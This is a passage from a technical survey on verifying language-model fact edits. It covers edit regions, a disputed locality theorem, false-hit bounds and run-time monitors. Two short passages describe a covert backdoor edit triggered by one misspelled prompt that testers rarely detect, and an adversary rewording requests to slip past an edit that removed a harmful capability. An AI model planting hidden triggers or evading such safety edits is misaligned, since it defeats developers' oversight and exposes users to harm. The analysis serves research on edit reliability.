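If one key is much closer than the others, n is almost equal to that key, and the query moves towards it. An unrelated prompt gives similar weights to many keys, and Fang and colleagues argue that its query therefore moves very little. They take only one step because more steps could also pull unrelated prompts towards stored edits.

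The step can turn a query by at most arcsin(0.1/0.9), or about 6.4°. A threshold of 0.85 requires the query to end within 32° of a key, so every matching activation must start within about 38° of one. If the test used these standard settings, most of the additional paraphrases must have been only slightly outside the original cap. The threshold stayed fixed in the comparison, so a plain cap a few degrees wider might have included many of them.

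Strictly, adding an entry moves the existing boundaries, because n depends on every stored key and a new entry changes the average. Fang and colleagues also write that the boundaries don't move, and the effect does seem small in practice. After 50,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, the scores for edited prompts, paraphrases and unrelated questions were all still above 89%. On WikiBigEdit, where HoReN changed about a third of the answers it should have left alone, it also answered fewer paraphrases correctly (75% to 77%).

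### What a learned region costs the proof

It is easy to test whether an activation h belongs to a PENME region. The program computes g(h) and checks whether

‖g(h) − g(k)‖ < δ

where δ is the edit's threshold. In the learned space this is a ball, but the set of original activations that satisfy it can have a complicated shape.

For example, suppose an activation is a single number and g(h) = ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h), which equals |h|. If the key is 3 and the threshold is 1, the region consists of the numbers between 2 and 4 and those between −4 and −2. These are two separate pieces, so the region isn't convex. A margin of h − 1 is positive throughout the piece that contains the key and negative throughout the other, so a proof that covered only activations near the key would miss every failure.

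With Llama-2-7B, PENME's projection has 4,096 ReLUs, which could be on or off in up to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations. The projection is also trained to ignore differences in wording, so the region may extend far in directions that reflect wording. A verifier would have to show that the later layers give the right answer there too. Casadio and colleagues don't face this problem because their classifier takes the same vectors that define the boxes as input.

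The region's shape makes the proof harder only if the edited output varies within the region. PENME returns the same text for every match, so the answer needs no further proof. HoReN adds a stored vector to the layer's normal output, so its edited output varies from prompt to prompt. A verifier could use the 38° cap instead of HoReN's exact region, because the cap contains every activation that matches the key. A proof over the cap would be valid, but it would also have to cover activations that never trigger the edit.

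REP changes the region of a weight edit in a similar way. The keys that receive at least a given share of ROME's edit form a half-space. Once REP's adapter has moved some keys, the original keys that receive that share no longer form a half-space.

### A claimed limit on local edits

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) argues that no choice of weights can make an edit both fully effective and fully local. The argument relies on *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) reports such overlap between facts in several families of language models, but only after whitening the activations.

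Guo considers a matrix W that stores n keys w₁, …, wₙ of length 1 in d dimensions, where α = n/d is greater than 1. The overlap |wᵢ·wⱼ| between any two keys is at most c/√d. Suppose a weight change ΔW changes the value stored at wᵢ by exactly Δv. The theorem states that the average disturbance at the other keys is then at least

(c/√d)(1 − 1/α)‖Δv‖

The proof is by counting equations. Each row of ΔW has d entries, and requiring the exact change at wᵢ leaves d − 1 of them free. Keeping the other n − 1 keys undisturbed adds n − 1 equations, which the free entries generally cannot all satisfy when n exceeds d.

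The theorem is false as stated. Its assumption only limits the overlap from above, so if it holds for c = 1, it also holds for c = 100, and the theorem would then require a hundred times as much damage. A simple counterexample in three dimensions has three keys in a plane at 120° to one another and a fourth perpendicular to the plane. α is then 4/3, so the theorem requires some disturbance, but an edit along the fourth key changes nothing at the other three.

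A corrected version holds if the keys are spread evenly in all directions, meaning that the sum of wⱼwⱼᵀ over all keys is α times the identity matrix. ROME's formula then shows that the squared shares of the edit at the other keys must add up to at least α − 1. Their root-mean-square share is therefore at least about

√((1 − 1/α)/d)

This comes to about 1.1% of the edit with Guo's values for Llama-2 7B (d = 4,096 and α = 2.1). Evenly spread keys make it impossible to leave every output exactly the same, but a disturbance this small usually won't change the model's answers.

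#### The budget of 13 edits

Guo also adds up the disturbances from successive edits and concludes that Llama-2 7B can take about 13 rank-one edits before they damage other facts. In the thesis's experiments, ROME's retention of other facts fell from 90.8% after 10 edits to 84.1% after 15, which fits the prediction.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guo chose the tolerance for disturbance by looking at when retention declines. Other tolerances in the range the thesis considers give budgets from 6 to 19. The calculation also adds the disturbances as if they all pointed the same way. If they are independent instead, they partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of edits and the budget becomes about 160. For MEMIT, which spreads each edit over three layers, the predicted budget was 38, but retention had already fallen to 83.7% after 25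 edits.

The calculation also uses 4,096 dimensions, although the keys that ROME edits in Llama-2 7B have 11,008 entries. A ratio of 2.1 would mean about 8,600 features, which could fit in 11,008 dimensions without overlapping. Real models probably store many more facts than that, so some conflict is still likely, but its size is uncertain.

Results from Fang and colleagues suggest that the editing method matters more than any fixed budget. After 100 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, the score on unrelated questions was 1% with ROME and 88% with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit still scored 74% after 1,000 edits and 95% on a model with 32 billion parameters.

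#### Edits outside the theorem

The theorem covers only changes to a matrix, whose effects are always linear. A gated edit with a small enough ball can act fully on one key and leave every other stored key alone, as GRACE already does. GRACE's weakness is that its balls miss paraphrases. The theorem doesn't address paraphrases, because Guo uses "perfect generalisation" to mean that the edit has its exact intended effect at a single stored key.

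Guo allows an exception for models with *disentangled* features, whose directions don't overlap. One way to look for such features is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that expands an activation into a much longer vector whose entries are mostly zero. If the longer vector has at least as many dimensions as there are features, each feature can have its own direction, and editing one need not change the others.

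In the best case, one entry would be positive exactly when a prompt asks for Slovenia's continent, whatever the wording. A threshold on that entry would then cover every prompt that should receive the edit and no others. Experiments would have to show whether a model has such a feature, and a proof about the later layers would still have to handle another learned, nonlinear map.

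## What can be promised about prompts nobody has tested?

Experiments show whether the activations of tested prompts fall in the region, but an edited model will also receive untested prompts. An editor can bound the probability that an untested prompt's activations fall in the region, estimate that probability from a sample, or have the system check each prompt as it arrives.

### Bounding the chance of a false hit

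Sutton and colleagues prove a bound on how often random prompts trigger one of their detector neurons, which fires when the normalised activation lies in a small cap around the edited prompt's activation. The bound depends on how widely the activations of random prompts are spread, which they measure by *intrinsic dimension*. Draw two prompts independently from a distribution D, and let x and y be their activations. For a chosen threshold δ, the intrinsic dimension is

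n = −1 − log₂ P((x − y)·y ≥ δ)

Each increase of 1 in n halves the probability on the right. The −1 makes n equal to d when δ = 0 for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball.

When activations have length 1, the condition is the same as x·y ≥ 1 + δ, so n depends on how often two random prompts have activations that point in nearly the same direction. The theorem uses δ = 2θ(θ − 2), where θ is the detector's threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.005, two activations count as close if their cosine is at least 0.98, which puts them at most 0.2 apart. The theorem then states that

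P(a random prompt triggers the detector) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2)

To prove the bound, suppose the detector fires on a random prompt with probability q. It fires on both of two independent prompts with probability q². When it does, both activations lie in the same cap of radius 0.1, so they are at most 0.2 apart. By the definition of n, two random activations are that close with probability 2^(−(1 + n)). So q² is at most 2^(−(1 + n)), and q is at most 2^(−(1 + n)/2).

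If n is 5, at most 12.5% of random prompts trigger the detector. If n is 20, at most 0.07% do.

The proof doesn't use the cap's position, so the bound holds for every edit, including one whose key lies where activations are most crowded. For a typical edit, the bound is very loose. If the edited prompt is a random draw from D, the average chance that another prompt triggers its detector is at most 2^(−(1 + n)), without the square root. With n = 20, that is about 0.00005%.

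### The measured rates

The table shows the results when Sutton and colleagues stored 10,000 CounterFact edits in one inserted block. Mamba is a language model that is not a transformer. The values of n follow from the reported bounds.

| Model and layer | Test prompts | n | Bound for one detector | Measured false hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | Wikipedia | 20 | 0.07% | 0% |
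| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | other CounterFact prompts | 17 | 0.18% | 0.08% |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | Wikipedia | 17 | 0.22% | 0% |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | other CounterFact prompts | 16 | 0.27% | 0.02% |
| Mamba 1.4B, layer 33 | Wikipedia | 21 | 0.05% | 0% |
| Mamba 1.4B, layer 33 | other CounterFact prompts | 14 | 0.48% | 0.06% |

The measured rates are higher than the rate for a typical single detector, because a prompt counts as a false hit if any of the 10,000 detectors fires on it. Sutton and colleagues also built detectors for 1,000 single edits and ran them on a broad collection of other text. The average false-hit rate was zero for Llama and GPT-J and 0.016% for Mamba.

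The guarantees depend heavily on the layer and on the detection threshold θ. In the middle and later layers of all three models, an edit's detector fired on almost no other prompts from the same dataset. Early layers had a lower intrinsic dimension and therefore weaker guarantees, and in Mamba's early layers many detectors fired on each other's prompts. Edits worked best about halfway through the model, where the intrinsic dimension was highest. With θ at 0.05 instead of 0.005, the bound for prompts from the editing datasets was about 10% or more in most layers.

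In layer 18 of GPT-J, subtracting the average activation before normalising raised n from 13.9 to 16.7, which lowers the bound from 0.57% to 0.22%. However, the measured false-hit rates were similar with and without the subtraction.

### Limits of the bound

The bound applies only to prompts drawn from D. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 asks which continent Slovakia is in, and every such prompt triggers the Slovenia detector. These prompts add only 0.001 percentage points to the overall false-hit rate, but the edit gives a wrong answer to every one of them. On a geography quiz site where a tenth of the prompts ask that question, at least 10% of prompts would be false hits. The value of n for that site's prompts couldn't be above 5.6, regardless of its value for Wikipedia.

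It also covers only one detector at a time. For 10,000 detectors, the individual bounds add up to far more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. Keeping that sum below 1% would require n to be at least 39.

Nobody knows n exactly, so Sutton and colleagues estimate it from samples, such as 20,000 Wikipedia texts, which form about 200 million pairs. If only one of those pairs were close, the estimate of n would be about 27, so a sample of this size can't show that n is as high as 39. Many pairs also share texts, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. One rigorous approach is to split the texts into 10,000 separate pairs. If none of these is close, we can conclude with 95% confidence that a detector fires on at most 1.7% of prompts. Testing one detector on all 20,000 texts and finding no hits gives a much lower limit for that detector, 0.015%. The theorem's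 advantage is that a single estimate covers every edit anyone might make later.

The theorem limits how many prompts can enter the region, but an edit also has to cover enough rewordings of its own prompt. If D consists of those rewordings, the theorem puts an upper limit on coverage. A detector can cover 90% of them only if at least 81% of all pairs of rewordings are within 0.2 of each other, which corresponds to an n of at most −0.7, close to the lowest possible value of −1. A good edit therefore needs n to be high for unrelated prompts and very low for its own rewordings.

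An experiment by Sutton and colleagues suggests that coverage may be low. In their setup, an attacker secretly edits a model to respond to one misspelled prompt. Other random misspellings of the same prompt rarely triggered the edit's detector. That helps an attacker hide the edit from testers, but a developer correcting a fact needs the edit to work however people type the question. The experiment probably understates coverage somewhat, because the researchers first discarded any trigger whose detector also fired on the correctly spelled prompt.

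### Estimating coverage from a sample

If an editor has proved that the wanted answer wins throughout S, then for prompts from any distribution,

P(the edit succeeds) ≥ P(the prompt's activation lies in S)

The right-hand side is the coverage, which the editor can estimate by drawing prompts at random and counting how many land in S. The *Clopper–Pearson bound* turns this count into a guarantee. If k of N independent prompts land in S, the 95% lower bound on coverage is the number q for which

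Σⱼ₌ₖᴺ C(N, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ʲ = 0.05

If k sampled prompts fall inside the region, the lower bound on coverage is the value q that would give only a 5% chance of seeing k or more inside. If all 300 sampled rewordings are inside, q³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so the lower bound is about 99.0%. If 285 are inside, the observed share is 95% and the lower bound is about 92.4%. The 95% confidence level means that the procedure gives a correct bound for at least 95% of the samples one might draw.

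If every sampled prompt falls inside the region, showing 99.9% coverage takes about 3,000 prompts, and showing 99.9999% takes about three million.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) similarly combined a proof for each prompt with a random sample of prompts. Their verifier explores a model's most likely responses to a prompt and calculates definite limits on the probability that the response meets a requirement. They called a prompt risky if the verifier proved that the model violates the requirement more than 10% of the time. For each task, they drew 300 prompts that paired a request with an adversarial system prompt. In a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts are risky for each of five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

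When the verifier couldn't decide whether a prompt was risky, Wadhwa and colleagues counted it as not risky, so their lower bound remained valid. Here, counting every prompt outside S as a failure also gives a valid lower bound, because the edit may work for some of those prompts.

#### Mistakes that invalidate the bound

The sample must be separate from the prompts that the editor used to choose S. A box drawn around 300 rewordings contains all 300 automatically, so that count is no evidence that it will contain the next one. Comparing several regions on the same sample also requires a correction, because one of them may do well by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) handles a similar problem, choosing among candidate prompts, by dividing the permitted error among the candidates. With 20 candidate regions, each would be allowed an error of 0.25%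 instead of 5%, and the lower bound for 300 out of 300 would fall from 99.0% to 98.0%.

The prompts must also be independent. Suppose the sample contains ten rewordings for each of 30 subjects, and the rewordings of a subject tend to fall either all inside the region or all outside it. The sample then amounts to about 30 observations, and if all of them fall inside, we can conclude only that coverage is at least 90.5%.

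A language model's answers to the same prompt can also vary. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson method to many answers to one fixed prompt, so its bound does not cover other prompts. Taking one answer from each of many prompts covers both kinds of variation, but only for the setting used to generate the answers. In a privacy test of Llama 3.2 3B, *Lumos* (2025) obtained a range of 0.94 to 0.99 from one answer per prompt, and an average range of 0.39 to 0.90 from all possible answers.

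#### When users write different prompts

The most serious problem is that people may not write prompts like those in the sample. A language model asked for 300 rewordings of "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" may produce 300 short English sentences, which would not show how far a long passage of earlier text can move a key. If a fifth of real prompts come from long chats or are in other languages, and none of them lands in S, then 99% coverage of prompts like those in the sample means only 79% coverage overall.

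This loss has a general limit. If the probability of every set of prompts differs by at most t between the sample's distribution and the users', coverage for users is at least the sampled figure minus t. But estimating t requires knowing what users write, and the editor doesn't have that information.

The sampled figure is almost irrelevant against an adversary. Suppose a developer has removed a harmful capability, and 99% of requests for it land in the proved region. Someone who tries 500 independent rewordings has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one outside it, and someone who searches deliberately will probably need fewer attempts. The edit may still work there, but the proof doesn't cover it. Including known attacks in the distribution, as Wadhwa and colleagues do, doesn't extend the guarantee to new ones.

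#### Why not test the answers directly?

An editor could instead run the whole edited model on the 300 rewordings and count the right answers. The model would answer every prompt in S correctly, and might also answer some outside S correctly, so this count would be at least the number of prompts in S. The region guarantee therefore adds nothing to an estimate of success on one distribution.

The region is more useful for properties that a single run can't check, such as whether the answer stays the same under any small disturbance of the activation. Checking whether a prompt's activation lies in S also requires running only the earlier layers, which the edit doesn't change. An editor can therefore record activations once and reuse them for many candidate edits at that layer, or collect new prompts later and measure coverage again without repeating the proof.

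### Checking each prompt as it arrives

A system can check whether each prompt it receives lands in S, instead of proving in advance that every intended prompt will. Verification researchers call this an *assume-guarantee* approach. They prove the property under an assumption, and a *run-time monitor* warns whenever the assumption fails.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used this approach on a network developed by Audi that reads camera images and suggests where a car should drive next. They wanted to show that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. Like the set of prompts about Slovenia's continent, the set of images of roads that bend right has no usable formal definition. Their method has four steps:

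1. Train a small classifier, the *characteriser*, to recognise a right-hand bend from the activations in a layer near the output.
2. Run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer. If one neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the region allows it that range.
3. Prove that no activation in this region makes the characteriser report a right-hand bend while the later layers suggest steering far left.
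4. While the car is driving, raise a warning if any neuron leaves its range.

They proved this property under the assumption that activations stay in the region. They could not prove the stronger property that the network never suggests steering straight ahead on a right-hand bend, and they suspect the problem lies in the network itself. Recording a separate range for each neuron often gave too large a region, so they sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons.

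The characteriser can also fail. For some properties, such as whether there is traffic in the next lane, it did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the late layers had discarded this information because the network's output didn't depend on it.

The guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image has the property but the characteriser misses it. This figure can be misleading for rare properties. If 2% of images show a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses half of them, the guarantee holds with a probability of 99%, although the proof omits half of the bends. Prompts about one edited fact are much rarer than bends in a road, so an editor should report the prompts that the test misses as a share of intended prompts, not of all prompts.

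### A run-time monitor for an edit

None of these monitoring papers applies the approach to model editing, but the basic mechanism would work there too. After the earlier layers have run, the system would test whether the activation lies in S. If it does, the guarantee applies to that prompt, even if nobody has seen it before.

The test would take little compute. An 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token, while comparing an activation of 4,096 entries with one key needs 4,096. Checking 10,000 keys would therefore add about 0.5% to the multiplications per token. A guarantee over a joint region would require a test at every token position, repeated for every token of the answer.

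The test can't determine whether the prompt asks about the edited fact, so there are four possible cases:

| | Activation inside S | Activation outside S |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt should receive the edit** | The proof guarantees the new answer | The edit may work or fail |
| **Prompt should not receive the edit** | The proof guarantees a wrong answer | The edit may or may not change the answer |

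The edit may still work when an activation lies outside S. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a proof that A implies P remains correct when A stops being true, but no longer justifies relying on P. An activation can also lie inside S even though the prompt doesn't have the intended meaning. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) point out the same limitation for image classifiers in *Outside the Box*.

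Nearly all of a car's camera images should fall inside the region, whereas nearly all prompts should fall outside the region for the Slovenia edit, because they concern something else. A warning on every activation outside S would therefore go off almost constantly. The monitor needs a second test, corresponding to the characteriser, that recognises prompts about Slovenia by other means. A search for the word "Slovenia" would be simple but would miss "Slovenija", while a trained classifier would make errors of its own.

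The approach is better suited to guarantees of containment. With ROME, an unrelated key should receive only a small share of the edit, and one inner product gives that share. The monitor could raise a warning whenever a prompt doesn't mention the subject but the share exceeds the proved limit.

If the wanted answer is a single known token, the system could skip the region and check that the later layers output that token. A proof is still useful because it lets developers know before release that the check can't fail for any activation in S.

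#### What to do on a warning

For driving, *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) suggests switching to reduced functions or a cautious manoeuvre. A language model could look up the fact in a trusted source, tell the user that it is unsure, or pass the question to a person. Going back to the unedited model is safe if the edit adds a minor fact, but not if it removes a harmful capability. In that case, refusing to answer would be safer.

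The system could also try to prove the property for the new activation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) combines monitoring with verification during operation for neural networks that control physical systems. Verifying a language model is currently far too slow for this, but the system could save the prompt for later analysis.

Saved prompts would help with coverage too, provided that someone labels which ones should have received the edit. They come from real users, so they avoid the main weakness of a sample of generated rewordings. Developers could use the labeled prompts to enlarge the region, then repeat the proof. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) describes earlier monitors that adapt similarly, through human input and retraining. The paper's own monitor also records activations from misclassified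 inputs, so it can return "uncertainty" as a third verdict. An editor could likewise record the activations of known false hits, such as the Slovakia prompt, and treat nearby activations as uncertain.

### How often monitors raise false alarms

A monitor that raises too many warnings is of little use, because people start to ignore it or switch it off. The available evidence comes mostly from image networks much smaller than a language model.

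Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons in a late layer were on or off for each correctly classified training image. Their monitor raised a warning if a new image produced a pattern that had not been recorded. They then enlarged the set of accepted patterns by allowing one or more neurons to differ from a recorded pattern.

| Images | Neurons allowed to differ | Images that raised a warning | Share of warnings that were real errors |
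|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

Enlarging the set made each warning more likely to indicate a real error, but the monitor also missed more errors. The digit classifier was wrong on 1.19% of images. By the figures in the table, the strictest monitor caught about 69% of those errors and the most permissive one caught about 16%.

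Henzinger and colleagues' monitor used boxes around the recorded activations and took less than a millisecond per image. In one test on handwritten digits, making the boxes 9% larger removed all false alarms. The researchers found balls too coarse to be effective, because a ball has the same radius in every direction while neurons have different ranges. The region guarantees for language models in WARP and GRACE use balls, so they may have the same problem.

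Cheng reports that a false-alarm rate of 1% is unacceptable for autonomous driving. On a laboratory race track, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images. Cheng then enlarged the monitor's region to include every activation that a slightly disturbed training image could produce, using bound propagation to calculate how far the activations could move. This guarantees that no training image disturbed by up to the chosen amount can raise a warning. False alarms fell to 0.125%, while the monitor detected unusual conditions, such as darkness or ice on the track, about as often as before.

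Even a false alarm rate of 0.125% may be too high for constant use. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, give ten images per second as a realistic rate for a car. At that rate, evenly spaced false alarms would occur about every 80 seconds. If an edited language model received a million relevant prompts a day, the same false alarm rate would produce 1,250 false alarms daily.

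Box monitors would probably do worse on language models, because a box misses more new activations as the number of entries in each activation grows. With 4,096 independent entries, keeping false alarms below 1% would take about 800,000 recorded activations. Fewer would be enough if the entries were correlated, but someone editing a fact may have only a few hundred rewordings of it.

Making the region very large is an easy way to avoid false alarms, but Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised a warning. For an edit, the proof also has to hold across the larger region, which may include more prompts like the one about Slovakia.
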